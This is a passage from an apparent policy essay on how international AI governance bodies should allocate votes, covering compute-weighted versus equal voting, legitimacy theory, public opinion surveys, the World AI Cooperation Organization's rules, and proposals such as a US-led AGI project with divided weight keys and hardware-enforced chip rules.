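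Weak states may prefer an unequal institution to none. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that powerful states are generally a greater threat to weak ones when they act outside an institution than when they dominate it. Inside an institution, even a compute-rich state with many votes has to attend meetings, give reasons and follow some rules.

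However, the practical argument justifies less control than weighting votes by contribution would give. It supports requiring American consent to an order the United States would have to carry out, but not letting the United States outvote everyone else on what Kenya must do. Votes in proportion to compute would give the United States both powers.

Weighting votes by contribution also gives more authority to states that already have an advantage. A state that leads in compute could vote for licensing rules that its own firms can easily meet and newcomers cannot, which would increase both its lead and its votes. The size of a payment also does not show how much a state has given up. A country with a national income of $1 billion that pays $1 million gives up 0.1 percent of its income. One with an income of $30 trillion that pays $3 billion gives up only 0.01 percent, but would receive 3,000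 times as many votes.

### Votes for people and for those with most at stake

Weighting votes by population counts people in different countries equally, but governments would still cast the votes. In a country without free elections, a large population would give the rulers more votes without giving the people more control. Other states may also refuse to give India and China over a third of the votes between them.

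An elected parliament would partly answer both objections. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) describes a world assembly of up to 800 delegates, chosen by popular vote or by existing parliaments. Each of 193 countries would have at least two seats, which leaves 414 to distribute by population. India would have about 76 seats, China 72, the United States 19 and Tuvalu 2. India and China would together hold less than 19 percent of the seats. Laws would also have to pass the UN General Assembly, usually by three quarters or four fifths in both chambers. The proposal therefore gives people a voice but also creates many more ways to block a decision.

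Another approach is to compare what each party stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Thomas Christiano makes equal votes depend on roughly equal stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, concludes that Christiano must therefore regard law made by equal votes as illegitimate when the stakes are unequal. Christiano prefers an association of states that negotiate treaties with one another, and Lefkowitz thinks its real advantage is each state's freedom to decide whether to enter an agreement. That freedom gives states less protection from AI, because a government that refuses to sign a treaty can still suffer the consequences of an accident abroad. Comparing stakes also gives conflicting answers. American firms would lose the most from a ban on large training runs, but everyone might lose everything in a catastrophe that the ban could have prevented.

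Schwartzberg's formula combines several of these ideas by basing a state's weight on its share of world population, its share of UN budget payments, and an equal share for each member. Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* describes a later version that uses GDP instead of budget payments. The table gives the three parts equal weight and adds a hypothetical version with compute, assuming that India has about 1 percent of the total.

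| Basis for votes | United States | China | India | Smallest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | Almost 0 |
| Population, UN payments and equal share | 9% | 13% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Population, GDP and equal share | 10% | 12% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Population, compute and equal share | 26% | 9% | 6% | 0.2% |

With compute in the formula, the United States could block any decision that needed 75 percent of the votes but could not pass one alone. That resembles its position at the IMF, and the formula is a more plausible compromise than any of the pure systems. But giving the three parts equal weight is a political choice, and a state that gains from one part will ask for that part to count for more.

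### The right to rule

People who argue about legitimacy often mean different things by it. Buchanan and Keohane separate an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. An unpopular institution could still have the right to rule, while another could be popular without that right because it hides how it works.

On their account, a body with the right to rule may justifiably make rules and try to secure compliance. Its members also have a moral reason to comply with a rule whether or not they think it is a good one. If an AI inspectorate has this right, a state has a reason to admit inspectors even when it considers the inspection pointless.

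Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of states is enough for legitimacy. Many governments abuse their citizens and have no legitimacy to give an institution, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy may join only because staying out would be ruinous, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Worldwide democracy would in principle address that neglect, but they consider it infeasible because the world lacks a shared political community, a free press everywhere and the other institutions that make elections meaningful.

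They propose a less demanding standard. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. They then ask three further questions:

- Does it avoid persistent serious injustice, above all violations of the least controversial human rights?
- Does it provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and is there no feasible alternative that would do much better?
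- Does its conduct broadly match its own procedures and stated goals?

An institution can fall short on one of these standards and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Outsiders also need enough information to judge it and some way to challenge whom it answers to. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. They count it as a reason to presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds information that critics need.

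This standard does not require equal votes. A body with weighted votes could even have the stronger claim to legitimacy if the weighting led the main AI powers to accept real limits, while a body with equal votes but without those powers could not provide the benefits that justified creating it. But the same reasoning counts against a veto over inspections, and against letting the member that gains most from the voting weights block changes to them.

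The standard does little to answer the complaint that rich countries can dominate an institution or take an unfair share of its benefits. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that respecting basic human rights does not prevent this. They ask institutions to keep the question of what fairness requires open to informed challenge, because people disagree about it. This may not satisfy a small state that can publish its criticisms but never win a vote.

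### What the public accepts

Surveys can measure whether people believe that a body has the right to rule. The most direct test of equal votes is *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), which surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Respondents read one positive statement about the UN's work on conflict or climate change, or about the IMF, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave its rating without reading a statement.

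| What the statement was about | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues combined the results for conflict, climate change and the IMF. Equal say had the smallest effect, and it was not significant for any of the three subjects separately. The six effects differ little in size, so their ranking is less certain than the finding that several qualities matter.

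Some participants in the experiment read that states had an equal say in an organisation, while others read nothing about how much say each state had. None read that some states had more votes. Dellmuth and colleagues note that people react more strongly to negative information than to positive, so learning about a great power's privileges could reduce perceived legitimacy more than learning about equality raises it. They also cite a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which found that organisations giving major states a special say were seen as less legitimate.

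Moving from consensus to majority voting seems to matter little to the public. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, described different versions of a global climate agreement to 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States. Some versions used majority voting and others consensus, and some took effect automatically while others needed approval by national legislatures. Neither change had a significant average effect on perceived legitimacy, although respondents understood that their country would lose control. Among people more interested in international politics, giving the agreement more authority made it seem more legitimate. The experiment did not include weighted votes, and an AI limit that threatened a major national industry might provoke a stronger reaction.

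People's views also depend on whether their own country gains. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN that differed in nine features. According to a University of Oxford summary, respondents in China, Russia and the United States on average wanted to keep their governments' vetoes on the Security Council, while those in the other three countries were significantly less supportive of those vetoes. Yet both groups favoured extending the veto to other important states, so the less supportive group did not object to veto power in principle. Respondents also liked the idea of a second UN chamber, and preferred that its members be directly elected rather than drawn from national parliaments.

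### Surveys about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment on AI regulation in December 2025, with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between proposals that favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Favouring safety over innovation raised a proposal's chance of selection by 12 percentage points, while favouring international over national rules raised it by only about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so support for an international body is weakest in the two countries whose participation it most needs.

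Public support also depends on who takes part and who leads. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024 for *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. The survey described hypothetical AI agreements that varied in the number of participating countries, from 40 to 160, and in which government or organisation had drafted them. Respondents strongly preferred broad participation, and across the six countries they preferred the UN as leader to the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. A draft from one of the AI powers may therefore start at a disadvantage, whatever voting rule it contains.

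American attitudes are less settled. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a type of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. Yet 72 percent of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale.

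These preferences conflict once people have to choose. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence drops sharply when the question makes clear that the United States would give up some control. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. A body that seemed to be run by either power would probably struggle to win the trust of the other's public.

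Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Gallego and colleagues varied the voting rule, so their results are not evidence for either weighted or equal votes. An experiment that described the same AI body with equal votes, compute-weighted votes and a double majority would fill this gap.

### What governments want

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping presented China's new World AI Cooperation Organization at the same event as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries). An institution could meet Guterres's demand for participation and still give some countries far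 more voting power than others.

China has also been more open than the United States to international oversight, provided it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Developing countries are a majority of UN members, and China has close ties with many of them, so equal votes for each state would suit it much better than votes weighted by compute. China has been less committed to equality where it already has an advantage, as with its vetoes on the Security Council and at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

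The United States has objected to central control of AI as such. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle the growth of something he called bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). That week, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift into global governance and that countries should build their own ability to understand and use the technology (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington also planned to press other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

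The best version of the objection to a central body is that voters can remove a national government that regulates AI badly but cannot remove an international council. This objection also weakens the case for weighted votes, because a government that rejects any central body may not join even if offered more votes. The offer would then give up equal voting without gaining a member. But governments can change their minds or be replaced, so this is more an argument against conceding weighted votes in advance than against ever conceding them.

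Developing countries have good reason to complain about representation. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. But much of what these countries have asked for is access to technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money were scarcest. African governments meeting in Kigali that April backed a plan for a $60 billion African AI fund. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda produced a guide to AI policy for small states, to help governments with few specialists learn from one another.

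These countries also have different interests in voting rules. India would do far better under population weights, and Rwanda under equal votes. African states can gain from either system if they act together, because Africa has both many states and many people. Countries can therefore all demand a voice without all supporting one state, one vote.

### Access in place of votes

China and the United States have both offered other countries some form of access. Xinhua describes the new Chinese-led organisation as a step towards making AI a public good that benefits all. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, rejected a global governance framework and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Such offers could make up for having fewer votes, but only if the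 benefits are large and likely to last.

Suppose a decision would leave a small state worse off by 100 units, and weighted votes raise the chance of that decision from 10 percent to 30 percent. The small state's expected loss from having fewer votes is 20 units. Guaranteed access to AI, worth 25 units, would more than make up for this loss. But if there is a 40 percent chance that the leading state will withdraw access, the offer is worth only 15 units, and the small state should refuse it. The leading state is also most likely to withdraw access during a dispute, which is when the small state would most need its votes.

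The form of compensation therefore matters. A company can cut off online access to a model within minutes. Chips in a data centre on the recipient's territory are harder to take back, though they need maintenance and eventually replacement. Money paid in advance is the safest, and a poor state can spend it on whatever it needs most.

A share of revenue would mean little unless the total were very large. If a joint AI project earned $100 billion a year and gave a tenth of it to the roughly 6.4 billion people outside the United States and China, each would receive about $1.60. If it earned $10 trillion, each would receive about $160, which would matter a great deal in the poorest countries. Poor states could reasonably accept a small payment now plus a fixed percentage of any later windfall.

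Access and revenue can make up for having fewer votes on how to share gains better than they can for having fewer votes on safety. A state can decide whether cheap computing time is worth a smaller say over research priorities. But neither access nor revenue can repair the damage from a catastrophe, and more access might increase the risk if it spread dangerous systems. States that accept fewer votes therefore have reason to keep some collective power to stop safety limits from being loosened, and to require their consent for any change to the terms of their compensation.

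## How the AI bodies created so far take decisions

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) promises poorer states access to AI without asking them to accept fewer votes in return. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and by November it had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first state to do so.

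In June 2026, when WAICO was still a proposal, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal structure. The five possible points were for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement signed a month later provides for all five.

### WAICO's voting rule

According to an analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, the agreement creates a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council meets in plenary every year and elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. Its quorum is two thirds of all members. The Council must try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, a decision passes with two thirds of the members present and voting.

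Under this rule, the result depends on the number of members in favour, and Magliveras describes no weights, vetoes or reserved seats, so each member evidently has one vote. Like any other member, China can prevent a consensus, but the matter then goes to a vote. If all 38 founding members vote, China needs 12 others on its side to block a decision.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
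|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 193 | 129 | 86 | 129 |

The table assumes that every member present votes. Magliveras puts the minimum at 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three, but those figures hold only if one of the members present abstains. Even without abstentions, 18 of the 38 founders could decide for the whole organisation if 12 stayed away.

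WAICO could start with only three members, because the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. After China ratified it, two more were needed. If both came from small states, those states could together outvote China in an organisation that it had proposed and was hosting. Magliveras worries instead that so small a body would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. He expects the low threshold to ensure an early start, but thinks WAICO's future will be in doubt if other states do not join.

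Any state can join if the Council approves, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Magliveras does not describe how members can amend the agreement, and the amendment rule could matter more in the long run than the present voting rules. If two thirds of the members could change the agreement for everyone, China and 25 allies could introduce weighted votes even if the other 12 objected. If every member had to ratify a change, equal votes would be close to permanent.

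### Who pays for WAICO

The Council sets each member's annual contribution using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries, and its top class pays 50 times as much as the lowest ordinary class. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 founders paid an average of three, China would supply 50 of 161 units, or 31 percent of the dues, and have one of 38 votes.

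The scale of contributions is borrowed from another organisation, which gives China some protection against the other members voting to make it pay for everything. The protection is incomplete because the Council adopts the financial regulations and can adjust contributions for ability to pay.

WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve the contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. That safeguard will be hard to apply to a gift that favours one legitimate purpose over another, as donors' money has done at the World Health Organization. For example, a Chinese AI company that paid for a large training programme would influence which of WAICO's aims took priority without distorting them.

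### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality. The panel summarises research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

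The Assembly approved the first 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel, so each country's nationals hold 5 percent of the places, far below the American share of the world's compute.

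The vote is a clear case of a compute-rich state losing when every state has an equal vote. But the defeat had very little effect on the United States, because the panel cannot inspect a data centre or require an American company to open its models to examination. The vote is therefore weak evidence that such a state would accept defeat on something important.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all UN members, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, but participants do not vote on policy. At the first session, in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation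 Organization*. Because there was no policy vote, neither government had to win a majority or compromise.

Magliveras doubts that the UN process can produce binding rules on AI. He suggests that if WAICO wrote its own rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its deliberations. In that case, a decision by two thirds of WAICO's members could affect states that had no vote on it.

### Partnerships, pledges and bilateral talks

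The other main arrangements have fewer members and depend even more on agreement. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 among mostly advanced economies and merged in 2024 with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich democracies. The partnership had 44 members at the time. The OECD's convention gives each member one vote, so the United States, which has paid close to a fifth of the core budget, has the same formal vote as Iceland. Decisions require mutual agreement, so any member can stop one by voting against it. A member can also abstain, which lets the others go ahead without binding it.

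Nine countries and the European Union formed the network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members develop testing methods together and issue joint statements when they agree. An institute can stay out of a project it dislikes, so members have little reason to vote.

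Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had joined. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to arrange outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory decides for itself how to keep its promises.

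After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The talks can produce nothing unless both governments consent. A voting rule for two members either requires both to agree or lets one decide alone, so no rule could give the United States only slightly more power to reflect its lead in compute. Without a formal procedure, it is also harder to know what the two sides have agreed. After a further meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

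| Arrangement | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China | Consensus, then two thirds of members voting |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The General Assembly appoints them; no role in setting policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members and other groups | No votes on policy; co-chairs write a summary |
| OECD partnership | 44 members in 2024, including the United States | Consensus |
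| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, including the United States | Agreement among those taking part |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Each signatory carries out its own promises |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Both must agree |

Guey and colleagues contrast two ways of admitting members. The OECD partnership and the institutes' network require shared values, while WAICO requires only that an applicant be a state. A values test can partly replace weighted votes, because a leading state has less to fear from its partners' equal votes if it helps choose partners that already agree with it on most questions. WAICO formally lacks this safeguard, though its Council can still reject applicants.

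The groups' memberships also overlap. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network, while Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD partnership. Governments in two groups can get training from one and testing methods from the other, which makes it harder for either group to set demanding conditions for membership.

### Why China took no extra votes

V2, the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as contributions do, implies that China should have more control over WAICO than the other members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members and notes that most have limited technology. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, but not the United States, India, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 are home to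 nearly half of the world's people. The share is closer to 40 percent by UN population figures, and China accounts for more than two fifths of that.

China's share of the group's compute must be larger still. China has about 10 percent of the world's compute. If the other members had 4 percent between them, China would have 71 percent of WAICO's total, close to the American share of the world's compute. If votes were proportional to compute, China could pass anything alone under the two-thirds rule. The other members would have no voting power, and it is hard to see why they would join. But China could have asked for something milder, such as a capped share of the votes or a veto over the budget, and it appears to have taken neither.

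WAICO's lack of binding powers largely explains why China did without formal control over it. According to Magliveras, its functions include matching states that need AI services with states that can supply them, building skills, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. It deals only with civilian AI. None of these functions lets a majority inspect a Chinese laboratory or order a Chinese company to stop training a model, and China could probably ignore a standard it disliked. By contrast, China kept a blocking share of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it had tens of billions of dollars of capital at stake and losing a vote could be expensive.

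Custom could also account for part of the difference, since weighted votes are standard in development banks but not in organisations for technical cooperation.

China also has good reason to think it will seldom lose a vote. The Soviet Union demanded a veto in 1945 because it expected to be outvoted, whereas China founded a body whose members mostly want something from it. When all 38 members vote, China needs only 12 partners to block a decision and 25 to pass one. Finding 25 is harder, but China starts with a favourable group, since these states came to Shanghai to sign an agreement it had proposed.

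Informal influence could give China more control than its vote does. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová notes that President Xi promised AI training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather warning system. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 similarly argues that training officials and coordinating research gradually shape what governments regard as good practice. Hosting the headquarters adds to China's influence.

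This is still a forecast, and Blablová acknowledges that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund its projects. The models may also give China less leverage than they seem to. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it no matter how it votes in WAICO. China could more easily withdraw training places, data centres and technical support. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, points out that companies cannot charge a lasting premium for models that anyone can run, so Chinese developers may struggle to finance this strategy for long.

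China probably also chose not to take extra votes because it wanted to attract members. Its Foreign Ministry responded to the ratification by inviting more countries to join, and Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, justified the organisation by arguing that developing countries are severely under-represented in AI governance. Extra votes for China would have undercut that argument. Blablová thinks WAICO may serve China partly by building a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Thirty-eight states have almost a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. If China wants their support there, offending them over votes in a body with few powers would make little sense.

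On this reading, the states with little compute also bring something WAICO needs, because an organisation that aims to speak for the developing world depends on their membership. China needs many of them to join, and most would lose little by staying out. The exchange behind V2 then favours these states, and equal votes are part of what China offers them for joining. V2 holds here only if membership itself counts as a contribution, which stretches the conjecture much as counting informal control did for CERN.

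These explanations could all be true, and one case cannot show how much each contributes. The lack of binding powers applies most widely, since none of the other arrangements can impose a limit on a member that rejects it, and none gives compute-rich states more votes. The wish to attract members fits WAICO well but not the OECD partnership, which screens its members and still treats them equally. Informal influence may matter most in Shanghai, but the evidence will have to come from WAICO's staffing, projects and budget once it begins work.

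WAICO also offers limited evidence about V2 because the United States is absent and there is no sign that it ever negotiated over the terms of joining. If it joined under the present rule, it would have one vote in 39, and 26 other members could outvote it. But the United States rejects central control of AI altogether, so its absence cannot be attributed to the voting rule.

China's reasons for accepting one vote among many in WAICO would be clearer if more were at stake. Members might one day create a large fund for data centres, or let the Council set binding rules for the models they use. If China then asked for weighted votes or a veto, it would seem to have accepted one vote because little was at stake. If it still accepted one vote, informal influence and the value of a wide membership would be more convincing explanations.

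## Voting rules in proposals for joint AI projects and agreements

WAICO's members can accept equal votes partly because WAICO cannot order any of them to stop building an AI system. Researchers have proposed bodies with far more power, either to build advanced AI jointly or to restrict it. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but five are detailed enough to show roughly who would be in control.

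| Design | Who could pass a decision alone | Who could block a major decision alone | What other states would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project to build AGI | The United States, on ordinary matters | The United States | Some equity and cheap access to AI |
| Chips that enforce shared rules | Nobody | Each named approver | Perhaps one veto to share |
| Company open to investors worldwide | Whoever holds most of the voting rights | The host government | A right to buy shares |
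| European AI laboratory | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Limited access without a vote |
| US–Chinese ban on superintelligence | Nobody | The United States and China | Debates by invitation, and AI for permitted uses |

### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the study of Intelsat, drew on its lessons to propose a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project for use in AI research. MacAskill offers the plan tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

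The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models on their own, with half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

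Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. If only equity held by countries counts towards the total, how much this matters depends on who holds the 23 percent.

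| Holders of the 23 percent | Votes that count | US share | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries and companies, half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies and individuals only | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |

The last row describes the project's first day. The United States would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. Until then, the draft treaty would let it amend the treaty alone, and even drop the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. The founders could prevent this by measuring the two thirds against all equity, including shares that carry no vote or remain unsold. The United States would then always have 52 of 100 points and need other countries' support to amend the treaty.

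Forethought lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that countries in good standing could not vote their reserved 10 percent unless they joined. Without those votes, the American share would start at 52 of 67, or 78 percent, and countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to bring it below two thirds.

If the United States can meet the two-thirds test alone, the only check on it is that five of the other eight founders must agree. Its Banzhaf share of power over major decisions would be 25 percent, each other founder would have 9 percent, and all other countries would have none. Under the draft treaty's rule, the United States would have 100 percent. The founders' test would also give a joint veto to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill chose for their role in the chip supply chain. The United States and its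 four English-speaking allies are only five of the nine founders, so they would need at least one of these four countries.

### The countries outside the founding group

MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, so China could join only by buying equity. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Even so, China would give up its own frontier training for very little control. If countries bought all 23 points and every country in good standing could vote, the non-founders together would have 33 votes and the founders 67, just over two thirds. China could never block a decision the founders agreed on, even if every other non-founder voted with it. A country with a strong AI industry would have good reason to stay out on these terms.

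Poorer countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Deciding who is in good standing is a major decision, so the founders would also control the terms of this compensation. A seat on the board would require more than 1 percent of the investment. If every country shared the reserved equity, India would receive about 0.9 percent, which is below the threshold for a seat.

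The founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's people, and Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill replies that the group may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say, since the likely alternative is an AGI under American control alone. His argument depends on the United States accepting limits on its power. He thinks it might do so to share costs, attract foreign scientists and secure its supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets. He admits that such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

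The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Members would have to settle permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This could leave the hardest bargaining until after the United States had what it wanted from the others.

### Divided keys and shutdown switches

A vote restrains the United States only if the country obeys the result. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) recalls that Britain helped to build the atomic bomb under written agreements that promised full cooperation after the war. In 1946, the United States cut its allies off from the technology, and Britain had to develop its own weapon at great expense.

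MacAskill's plan includes physical safeguards to stop this from happening again. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take at least six of the nine.

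Secret sharing, an established method in cryptography, can divide a key in this way. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on its curve, other than the one at zero. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the polynomial and therefore the key. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, because those points are compatible with every possible key.

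This protects the weights only while they are locked. A computer has to unlock the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building could then try to copy them. The founders would therefore also need chips that keep the weights hidden from whoever physically holds the chips.

The effect of the switches depends on how many founders must agree to use them. If one is enough, New Zealand could stop the entire project, a far greater power than its vote of around 2 percent gives it. If all nine must agree, the United States could prevent any shutdown. Requiring four would match the voting rule, under which four founders can block a major decision. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

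Votes would still have some force without these safeguards. If the United States ignored a decision, the Netherlands could stop selling it chipmaking machines, and foreign scientists could leave. But such pressure takes time, and a government that had just built AGI might need only a few months to become independent of its partners. For decisions about who controls a finished AGI, the safeguards probably matter more than the exact division of votes.

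### Named approvers or a count of votes

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the voting rule into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the chip and enforce rules such as a limit on the size of training runs. Changing the rules would take a software update, which the processor would accept only if it carried the right cryptographic signatures. A government that lost a vote would have to defeat the hardware or find other chips to ignore the result.

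Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to authorise an update. Under the approver system, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign, so each has a veto. Under a k-of-n vote, an update needs k of the n votes, and members may hold different numbers of votes. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto under either system. Suppose an update needs 75 of 100 votes and the United States has 20. The other states could agree on a rule that slowed down the type of chip American firms use most, or threaten to until the United States shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral, so a major state is safe only if it can block them alone. They say this takes n − k votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to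 pass an update. That would be 25 here, but blocking actually takes 26, because an update with 25 votes against it can still pass with the other 75.

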